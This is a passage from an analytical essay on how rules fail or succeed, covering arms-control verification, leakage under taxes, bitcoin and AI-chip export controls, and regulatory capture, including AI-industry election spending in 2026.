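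Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their most striking case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes. He had suspended them by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To get proof, inspectors had to visit his palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected his life, and the United States was then helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspectors at just those sites, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

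The negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s went better. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was a banned type without revealing the designs of other missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

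Coe and Vaynman credit this success to inspections that both sides came to see as less dangerous. That change in perception is hard to separate from politics, because it came partly from the Soviet leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev deciding that their generals had exaggerated the danger. Leaders who wanted a treaty less might have believed the generals. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore first asks why adversaries negotiate at all, and then turns to enforcement.

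The model also assumes that a state will respond if it catches its rival cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues in an occasional paper that the United States often does not. The institute says Washington keeps observing agreements long after opponents have stopped because it is so anxious to protect the negotiating process. If so, better detection would help less than the formula implies. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit the weapons that matter most to their aims.

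### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan spent nearly a third of its government budget on its navy in 1921. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons.

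The treaty of February 1922 followed his plan in most respects. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and construction was to stop for ten years, with a few exceptions. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936.

None of this required inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and naval attachés and newspapers could keep count. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit armies and air forces. An airline's factory could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so distinguishing civilian from military capacity would have required intrusive inspections. (The computer chips over which the United States and China now compete also have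 both civilian and military uses.) Britain refused such inspections because it did not want other countries to see how low its military stocks had run, especially France, which it had promised to defend.

The treaty held, and the competition shifted to cruisers. States could build any number of these, with guns of up to 8 inches and a weight of up to 10,000 tons. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, but navies now built to the maximum. By 1930 the British Empire had laid down 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan 12. The London treaty capped such ships at 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Empire and 12 for Japan. Japan then designed large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, just small enough to escape the cap, and the United States responded with cruisers carrying fifteen 6-inch guns.

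Competition shifted from battleships to cruisers, whose numbers the countries had not limited. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade, while the United States wanted fewer large ones that could cross the Pacific. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed over the same dispute. Fear of inspectors does not explain the omission, since cruisers were nearly as easy to count as battleships. Treaties may therefore leave out weapons because the parties cannot agree on limits, as well as because they cannot verify them.

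Cost clearly helped to bring the treaty about, but the timing of later events suggests that the treaty had an effect of its own. Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no battleships from 1923 to 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day, and Japan and the United States began new ones before the end of 1937. Some of this building would have come anyway, because by then all three had more to fear from each other or from Germany, but it was not by chance that Britain began the day after the limits lapsed.

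### Frozen launchers, multiplying warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union declined. In 1972 they agreed to a similar freeze in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without its permission. The agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and it capped submarine launchers at 710 and 950, respectively.

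Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. It eventually replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones in the same silos, which added 1,100 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. By contemporary American estimates, US strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000. Missiles also became more accurate, which the agreement did not address.

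SALT I capped the number of missile launchers but did very little to slow the race to increase how much they could destroy. The cap did not constrain the United States, which had stopped adding silos in 1967. The Soviet Union was still building silos, so the agreement probably prevented some construction there. American negotiators could have pressed harder for a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, but the United States was ahead in that technology and wanted to use its lead.

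The companion treaty on missile defence did more to weaken the reaction between the two sides, because a country whose rival builds defences has a reason to build more missiles to get through them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and two years later they cut this to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that negotiators may have (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in this treaty. Cost also limited missile defence. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it, because Congress thought it was not worth the money.

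Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, goes further and argues that the search for stability cannot explain why the superpowers negotiated. He sees arms control as one part of a joint effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent war by containing challenges to their dominance. If he is right, a freeze that let warheads multiply was less of a failure to its makers than the number of weapons suggests. A treaty between rivals would then be a way they may protect themselves from outsiders, which is different from a check imposed on them.

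### The states that never built the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, fits Cameron's description well. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the original five, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

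Nobody can say how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty, though it is often credited with the gap between Kennedy's 25 and the actual nine. Kennedy gave his figure as a warning while he was seeking a ban on nuclear tests. Many governments also had other reasons not to build bombs. Bombs are expensive, and allies of the United States could rely on American ones. When South Korea and Taiwan started programmes anyway, American pressure did much to stop them. Sweden had largely abandoned its own plans before it signed the treaty.

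The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is difficult to measure because states that don't want the bomb are the most willing to promise not to build it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to join nuclear agreements from its record with other treaties, then compared states with similar willingness. Those that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, though a government may have private reasons for joining that its record on other treaties does not reveal. Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret programmes while they were members.

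The NPT also avoids much of the conflict between proving compliance and exposing military secrets. Its inspectors work for an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than for a rival state, and they concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants. Coe and Vaynman point out that these facilities are large, few and slow to produce bomb material, whereas turning the material into a weapon is a small operation that an army can disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors can therefore check a limit on the material with fewer visits to military bases. They can still miss a weapons programme, as they missed most of Iraq's before the 1991 war.

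### How the arsenals shrank

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. At the beginning of 2025 it had about 12,240, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a fall of more than 80%. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) writes that treaties between the superpowers arguably kept the race from getting worse and helped both sides de-escalate, though he also credits military decisions and a good deal of luck.

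The American record allows a closer look, because the government has published the size of its stockpile for most years:

| Year | US warheads, excluding retired ones | What had happened since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 | The peak |
| 1989 | 22,217 | The forces retired many short-range weapons; no treaty limited total warheads |
| 1994 | 10,979 | The Cold War ended, and both sides withdrew most short-range weapons |
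| 2009 | 5,113 | The START I treaty was in force, and President George W. Bush ordered further cuts |
| 2023 | 3,748 | New START limited deployed strategic weapons |

Nearly three quarters of the fall came before December 1994, when START I, the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range weapons, came into force. Its signing in 1991 may have encouraged some of the earlier cuts, and the INF Treaty had already removed one class of missile. But the steepest drop, from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, owed most to President George H. W. Bush's decision, announced in September 1991, to withdraw nearly all American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. These reciprocal cuts look like Richardson's loop running in reverse once the grievances had shrunk.

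Politics therefore seems to have been the main cause of the decline and cost a strong secondary one, especially for Russia, which could no longer maintain the Soviet arsenal. Treaties had more effect on how well each side could monitor the other, and perhaps on how long the reductions lasted. Nobody verified the withdrawals of 1991, and the number of Russian short-range weapons has been in dispute ever since. By contrast, START I and its successor gave each side regular inspections and detailed data on the other's long-range forces.

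That successor, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under its rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it by five years in 2021. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension, to press Russia into talks on weapons the treaty did not cover, including Russian short-range warheads and some of the unusual new systems Vladimir Putin had announced. Russia had continued to develop new types of weapons outside the limits, as naval powers had with cruisers in the 1920s.

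Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. President Trump said that day that he would rather have experts work out a new and better treaty than extend the old one. The following week the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

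Such a promise can hold for a while, as the withdrawals of 1991 did, but each side now has to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other is keeping it. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they have room for, so either country could add hundreds without building a launcher, and the additions would be as hard to count by satellite as warheads were in the 1970s. China, which had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year, has refused to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A new agreement between Washington and Moscow would not bind China, so both would still have to react to what it does.

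## Displacement: activity moves to where the rule does not reach

Like a nuclear treaty that leaves out China, most laws bind only some of the places and products that matter. An activity can shrink under such a rule and grow outside it. Economists call the share that reappears leakage:

leakage = increase elsewhere ÷ reduction at home

net effect = reduction at home × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a country makes its steel mills cut output by 10 million tonnes a year. If foreign mills then make 3 million tonnes more, leakage is 30% and world output falls by 7 million tonnes. If they make 10 million tonnes more, leakage is 100% and world output does not change. A stricter rule can make up for moderate leakage, but hardly for high leakage. To lower world output by 10 million tonnes, the country has to cut its own by about 14 million at 30% leakage and by 100 million at 90%.

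Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the rule, so every leakage figure is an estimate.

People can escape a rule by moving the activity to another place, by switching to a substitute (as navies did when they built cruisers instead of battleships), or by inventing something they would not have needed without the rule.

### Share trading leaves Stockholm

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades, charging the buyer and the seller 0.5% of the price each. It doubled both rates in July 1986. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* gives the government's need for revenue as the main economic reason, though many people also resented the high pay in finance. The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so an American pension fund could avoid it by buying shares in the Swedish company Ericsson through a London broker.

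Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London when the total rate of Sweden's transaction tax reached 2%. Share prices and turnover fell after Sweden introduced the tax, but prices fluctuated as much as before.

Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, report that in 1987 a group of large American investors paid an average of 1.36% in tax to buy and later sell a Swedish share. By 1990 they paid only 0.26%, although the legal rate was still 2%. Their overall trading in Swedish shares changed little, so leakage among them must have been close to 100%. Leakage probably took several years to get that high because brokers abroad had to build up staff and expertise.

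Swedish investors found it harder to move their trading abroad. They had to set up a company or a residence there and pay the state three times the tax on a purchase and sale for any money they moved. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors tended to trade less instead. A lot of trading by people who could move cheaply therefore escaped the tax, but much less did among those who couldn't.

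Stockholm's share of trading in large Swedish companies, counting only Stockholm, London and New York, fell from 61% in 1988 to 52% in 1991. Sweden abolished its tax on stock trading in December 1991, but Stockholm's share was still only 56% the following year. London was attracting trade in other European shares at the time, so the tax can't explain the whole shift. Traders also prefer a market where they can easily find other traders, which gave them a reason to stay in London after the tax ended.

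Britain taxed share trading too, but much less of it escaped the tax. Its stamp duty, then 0.5%, was charged for registering the new owner of shares in a British company, wherever the trade took place. The same group of American investors paid nearly the full rate, and the duty raised £830 million in 1992–93. Some investors used American depositary receipts, certificates that represent shares held by a bank, but the tax authority charged triple the rate when shares went into such a scheme. *Financial Transaction Taxes* (2016) argues that the design of the taxes helps explain why Britain's is considered a success and Sweden's a failure, and notes that Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland thrive as financial centres despite having such taxes.

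### Bitcoin mining after the Chinese ban

A ban on bitcoin mining in one country raises the profit from mining in every other. Miners run computers that try to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds a batch of payments to bitcoin's public ledger and receives a reward in bitcoins. When fewer computers take part, the software makes the puzzle easier, so each remaining computer wins the same reward more often. China had about 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021. If all of it had vanished and nobody had replaced it, every remaining machine would have earned about 85% more.

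The Chinese government cracked down in the early summer of 2021. World computing power fell by up to 40%, as Verdict reports from data collected at Cambridge University, but Cambridge Judge Business School describes a recovery to a new high by early 2022. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and later Cambridge releases give each country's share up to January 2022. The 2026 figures come from the data service Hashrate Index, by way of Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%*:

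| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | below 12% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The figure of zero for China is probably too low. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, the Cambridge data suggest that miners there hid behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safe. But many must have stopped mining or left, because the world total fell so far.

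Bitcoin's price reached a record in November 2021, which would have attracted new machines even without China's ban. World computing power might therefore have been even higher in January 2022 without the ban. Leakage was clearly below 100% in the first months. Since then it has been hard to distinguish from 100%, because the bitcoin price and the cost of machines and electricity seem to determine total computing power worldwide.

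The ban probably did more for China's own aims, which included reducing financial risk and electricity use at home, but even there its success is uncertain. China's 12% share in 2026 is of a much larger total and comes to about 114 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, compared with roughly 80 before the ban. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sources with different methods. Chinese miners may still use less electricity than they did, since newer machines make far more guesses with the same amount.

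Displacement can also make the harm worse. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in *Joule* in 2022 that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, as miners gave up Chinese hydropower and moved to countries that burned more coal and gas. When the new location is dirtier, leakage measured in emissions can exceed 100% even if the activity has shrunk.

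### A tiny tax on bonds

In January 1989 Sweden extended its tax to bonds and other interest-bearing securities. Buying and later selling a bond with more than five years to run cost only 0.03% of its value in tax. Yet Campbell and Froot report that in the first week, bond trading was about 85% lower than in the summer of 1987, before the government had proposed the tax, and trading in futures on bonds and short-term government bills was about 98% lower.

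A future of this kind fixes the price of a bond or bill for a later date. A forward-rate agreement fixes an interest rate for a later period, so it can serve as almost the same protection or the same bet, but the tax didn't cover it. Forward agreements quickly replaced futures, and from mid-1989 they had the same expiry dates. Investors also moved into other untaxed securities, including notes with variable interest rates. The finance ministry had expected about 1,500 million kronor a year from the tax and received about 50 million. Hardly any of this trading went abroad, because signing a different contract at home was cheaper.

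Turnover recovered after parliament abolished the bond tax in April 1990, which is good evidence that the tax had caused much of the fall. It is less clear how much of the lost trading moved to forwards. Barr and Sellin put total money-market turnover at 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 and 532 billion in 1989. Some of the drop may be trading that stopped, and some may be trading in contracts the figures missed.

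A broader tax would have covered the forward agreements, but Campbell and Froot argue that no set of rates can treat all substitutes equally. If options on shares are tax-free, investors will trade those instead of the shares. If the state taxes options, an investor who trades them repeatedly to copy a share's gains and losses may pay more tax than a shareholder, while someone who buys a single option as insurance may pay less. In a study of more recent transaction taxes, the economist Maria Coelho finds that investors no longer seem to typically move trades across borders, because they have so many other ways to avoid the tax.

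### The chips China could not buy

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it tightened the rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply a processor with data. The United States is outside the Chinese chip industry's loop, but it is not a neutral regulator because it is China's rival.

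Export controls can encourage invention because customers who lose their supplier will pay for a replacement. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, made this argument in a report to the Trump administration reviewed by The Wire China. It warned that sales by Huawei, its main Chinese rival, would soar if Nvidia had to stay out of China. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but part of its prediction has come true. Its chief executive says its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero since 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, to gain most from the shift.

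Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which look like an invention prompted by the controls. The 950PR probably uses a slower memory than HBM, one that Chinese factories can already make in large numbers. Huawei designed the chip for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less than it does when an AI model writes its answer. Epoch AI estimates that about another third of the 2026 chips use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Those chips are evidence that the controls leak, but not that they have led to invention.

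The constraint is still severe. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It expects Nvidia's to equal 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls as an American official, calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

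The shortage affects Chinese buyers. According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), a Russian report based on Reuters, Chinese makers raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% within two months, partly because HBM had become more expensive worldwide. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's Eric Xu says his company now outsells Nvidia in China but admits that it can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

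These numbers allow a rough estimate of leakage. Until the United States tightened the controls in late 2023, China and a few other restricted destinations accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China still received a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026. Huawei's whole output would replace 19% of that. Leakage through Huawei must be lower, because China had subsidised chipmaking for years before 2022 and Huawei would have made some of these chips without the controls. Other Chinese makers, smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad add to the leakage. The total is probably well below 100%, though the assumed fifth is only a guess at what China would have bought.

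The Chinese government is now responsible for part of the gap as well. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing had already begun to push companies towards domestic chips after an earlier American ban on a weaker model. As in Stockholm, removing the restraint did not bring the customers back. ServerNews reports that the H200s Nvidia has since shipped to China account for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Xu argues for buying Chinese chips because, although they are slower, nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

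Leakage through invention can also grow over time. Chinese chipmakers have a large market nearly to themselves and can spend the revenue on better chips, so the controls may have strengthened a second self-reinforcing loop. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei's chips would still be slower, because its manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, therefore expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. The controls seem to delay China's supply of computing power more than they cap it, and part of the four-year gap predates 2022.

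### When little leaks, or the rule itself spreads

Industry groups have long warned that climate laws will drive factories abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) collected estimates from 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Without a tax on imports, estimates of leakage mostly ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. These estimates came from economic models, and different assumptions can produce very different results. Mustafa Babiker (2005), in *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, found leakage of up to 130% when energy-intensive industries could relocate.

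Studies of actual trade give more direct evidence. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with binding emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8%. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of a similar effect from the EU's emissions trading system, under which factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide. But the permits were cheap for much of the period they studied, and the industries most likely to leave got many of them free, so a stricter system might push more emissions abroad. Still, a large part of emissions comes from power stations, cars and heating, which people need near where they live.

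Strict rules can even spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide. In her account, companies do this when the market is too large to give up, the regulator is capable and strict, the rule protects consumers who won't move away, and making one version for everyone is cheaper. For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023. When a rule spreads this way, leakage is negative. If a reduction of 10 million tonnes at home leads to a further reduction of 2 million tonnes elsewhere, leakage is −20% and the total reduction is 12 million tonnes.

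Companies don't apply the strictest rule everywhere if they can cheaply separate customers by location. Shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary. The change removed the protection those users would have had under the regulation.

### What makes leakage high

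Leakage tends to be high when capital is mobile, moving is cheap and many jurisdictions will accept the activity. A bitcoin miner can ship the machines to any country with spare electricity, and an American fund needed only a different broker to avoid the Swedish tax. A cement company that moved, by contrast, would have to abandon a plant and pay to ship a heavy, cheap product back to its customers. Weak enforcement can have the same effect as a place without the rule, as when Chinese factories secretly made the banned gas CFC-11.

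Easy substitutes can undo a rule even if nobody moves, as the Swedish bond tax shows. Governments can limit displacement by attaching the rule to something that every version of the activity needs. Britain taxed the registration of shares, which most buyers wanted wherever they traded, and the EU regulates what companies sell to Europeans wherever they make it.

Control over a scarce input is especially useful for restricting a technology that many countries want. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make nearly all the advanced HBM, so the United States needed the cooperation of only a few governments and firms. Bitcoin mining had no comparable input that China could withhold from miners abroad. But a shortage also gives others a reason to develop a replacement, though Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced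 lithography machines until after 2030.

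## Capture: the regulated activity gains power over its regulator

A company that cannot move abroad or switch to a substitute can still try to change the rule or win over the people who enforce it. Economists call it capture when a regulated party gains influence over its regulator. Self-reinforcing technologies make capture more likely because the same growth that worries people also gives companies money to resist regulation.

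Capture can happen gradually. A growing industry can afford more lobbyists and campaign donations. It also employs most of the people who understand the technology, so the regulator depends on it for information and recruits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Even without bribery, a regulator may come to judge safety by the industry's own tests, an example of what Winner called reverse adaptation. Eventually whole regions depend on the industry's jobs and taxes, or the armed forces need its products, and politicians hesitate to support a strict regulator.

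Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, describes the general loop in which resources give a group political power, the group uses this power to shape institutions, and the institutions bring it more resources. He stresses that the loop can lock institutions in place but doesn't have to.

### Concentrated gains, scattered costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per person, too little for most people to spend even a day campaigning against the quota, but a refiner stood to gain enough to pay for a lobbyist. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this point from the economist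 Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose.

Stigler also argued that industries seldom ask the state for cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. Established firms would rather have the state keep newcomers out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since Congress created it in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously. In both industries, regulators restricted entry without stopping growth.

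An established industry can also use the state against a newer technology. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the 48 states and found that they allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railways specialised in long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. The railways' influence thus tightened the limits, while the farmers' influence loosened them.

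These examples do not establish what happens "as a rule". An article in ProMarket that otherwise defends Stigler's essay says he overclaims. Stigler acknowledged that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they cover, but he thought his theory explained these too. Although the essay is now closely tied to the idea of regulatory capture, he never used the phrase in it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

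### A brake that weakens as the industry grows

A small model shows why timing could matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real industry. Suppose that a technology of size x grows at rate p, and a regulator takes k off the growth rate, but k falls as the industry gains influence:

dx/dt = (p − k(x))x, where k(x) = k₀/(1 + x/c)

Here k₀ is the regulator's strength when the industry is tiny, and c is the size at which the industry has halved that strength. The brake exactly cancels the growth when k(x) = p, which happens at the size

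x* = c(k₀/p − 1)

If p is 0.3 per year, k₀ is 0.5 and c is 100, then x* is 100 × (0.5/0.3 − 1), or about 67. At a size of 50 the brake is 0.33, so the technology shrinks by about 3% a year. At 80 the brake is only 0.28, so the technology grows by about 2% a year at first, then faster as each increase further weakens the regulator.

Without a regulator, this technology doubles every 2.3 years and takes 6.3 years to grow from 10 to 67. A regulator who starts work after five years, when the industry has reached size 45, can reverse its growth. The same powers are not enough if the regulator starts two years later, when the industry has reached 82. A stronger law could still reverse the growth then, but the industry would have more influence over whether the law passed.

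Making the regulator harder to influence, so that c doubles to 200, raises the threshold to 133 and gives the government one more doubling time, 2.3 years, to act. Doubling the initial strength k₀ instead raises the threshold to 233 and gives the government 4.2 more years. If k₀ is below p, however, the brake is too weak from the start, and making the regulator harder to influence does not help.

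The model leaves out the industry's opponents, who may also gain supporters as it grows.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

When the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. Two years later, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers said they did not know enough to be sure the reactor would be safe. The AEC initially withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. In 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

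In 1964–65 the AEC had scientists update an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident. They estimated up to 45,000 deaths, compared with 3,400 in the original. The AEC did not publish the results, which came out only in 1973.

By then the AEC was losing its freedom to favour the industry. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not properly considering the environmental effects of new reactors. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion.

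The AEC clearly had conflicting duties, but it is a less clear case of capture, because Congress created the conflict before there was much of an industry to capture the agency. The AEC also fits the threshold model badly. It was most lenient in the 1950s, when the industry was tiny, and had become much stricter by 1974, when the country had around fifty working reactors. Building more reactors led more neighbours to object, and some went to court.

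### Measuring capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that people often assert capture without showing it. A decision that pleases an industry may also be good for the public, so they want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having none.

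Banking offers an unusually good test because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares how the two groups rated the same banks, which largely rules out that one group had worse banks to inspect. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed where state examiners were comparatively lenient.

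The researchers found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and perhaps had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that the examiners were hoping for bank jobs. These findings are good evidence that regulators go easier on an industry when their region depends on it, even if nobody has lobbied them.

Future jobs do seem to influence regulators elsewhere. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other possible employers, especially in years when the firms were hiring, which familiarity with their later employers' work would not easily explain. The movement of staff can therefore weaken regulation, but its effect in one agency is a poor guide to its effect in another.

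### AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 American elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. One of them, Leading the Future, received $50.3 million between August and December 2025, according to its official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). About half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. By the end of March the group had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the group's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

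A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stricter rules. Citation Needed's *Public First* names the AI company Anthropic as the network's chief funder. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts all donations of this kind by AI developers and leading industry figures at more than $180 million.

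NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results. Its spending totals are higher than those Citation Needed compiled from filings, probably because they cover a longer period and more kinds of spending:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign spending in the compiled filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Total reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |
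| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

The number of winners is a poor measure of influence, because many of the candidates Leading the Future backed ran in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

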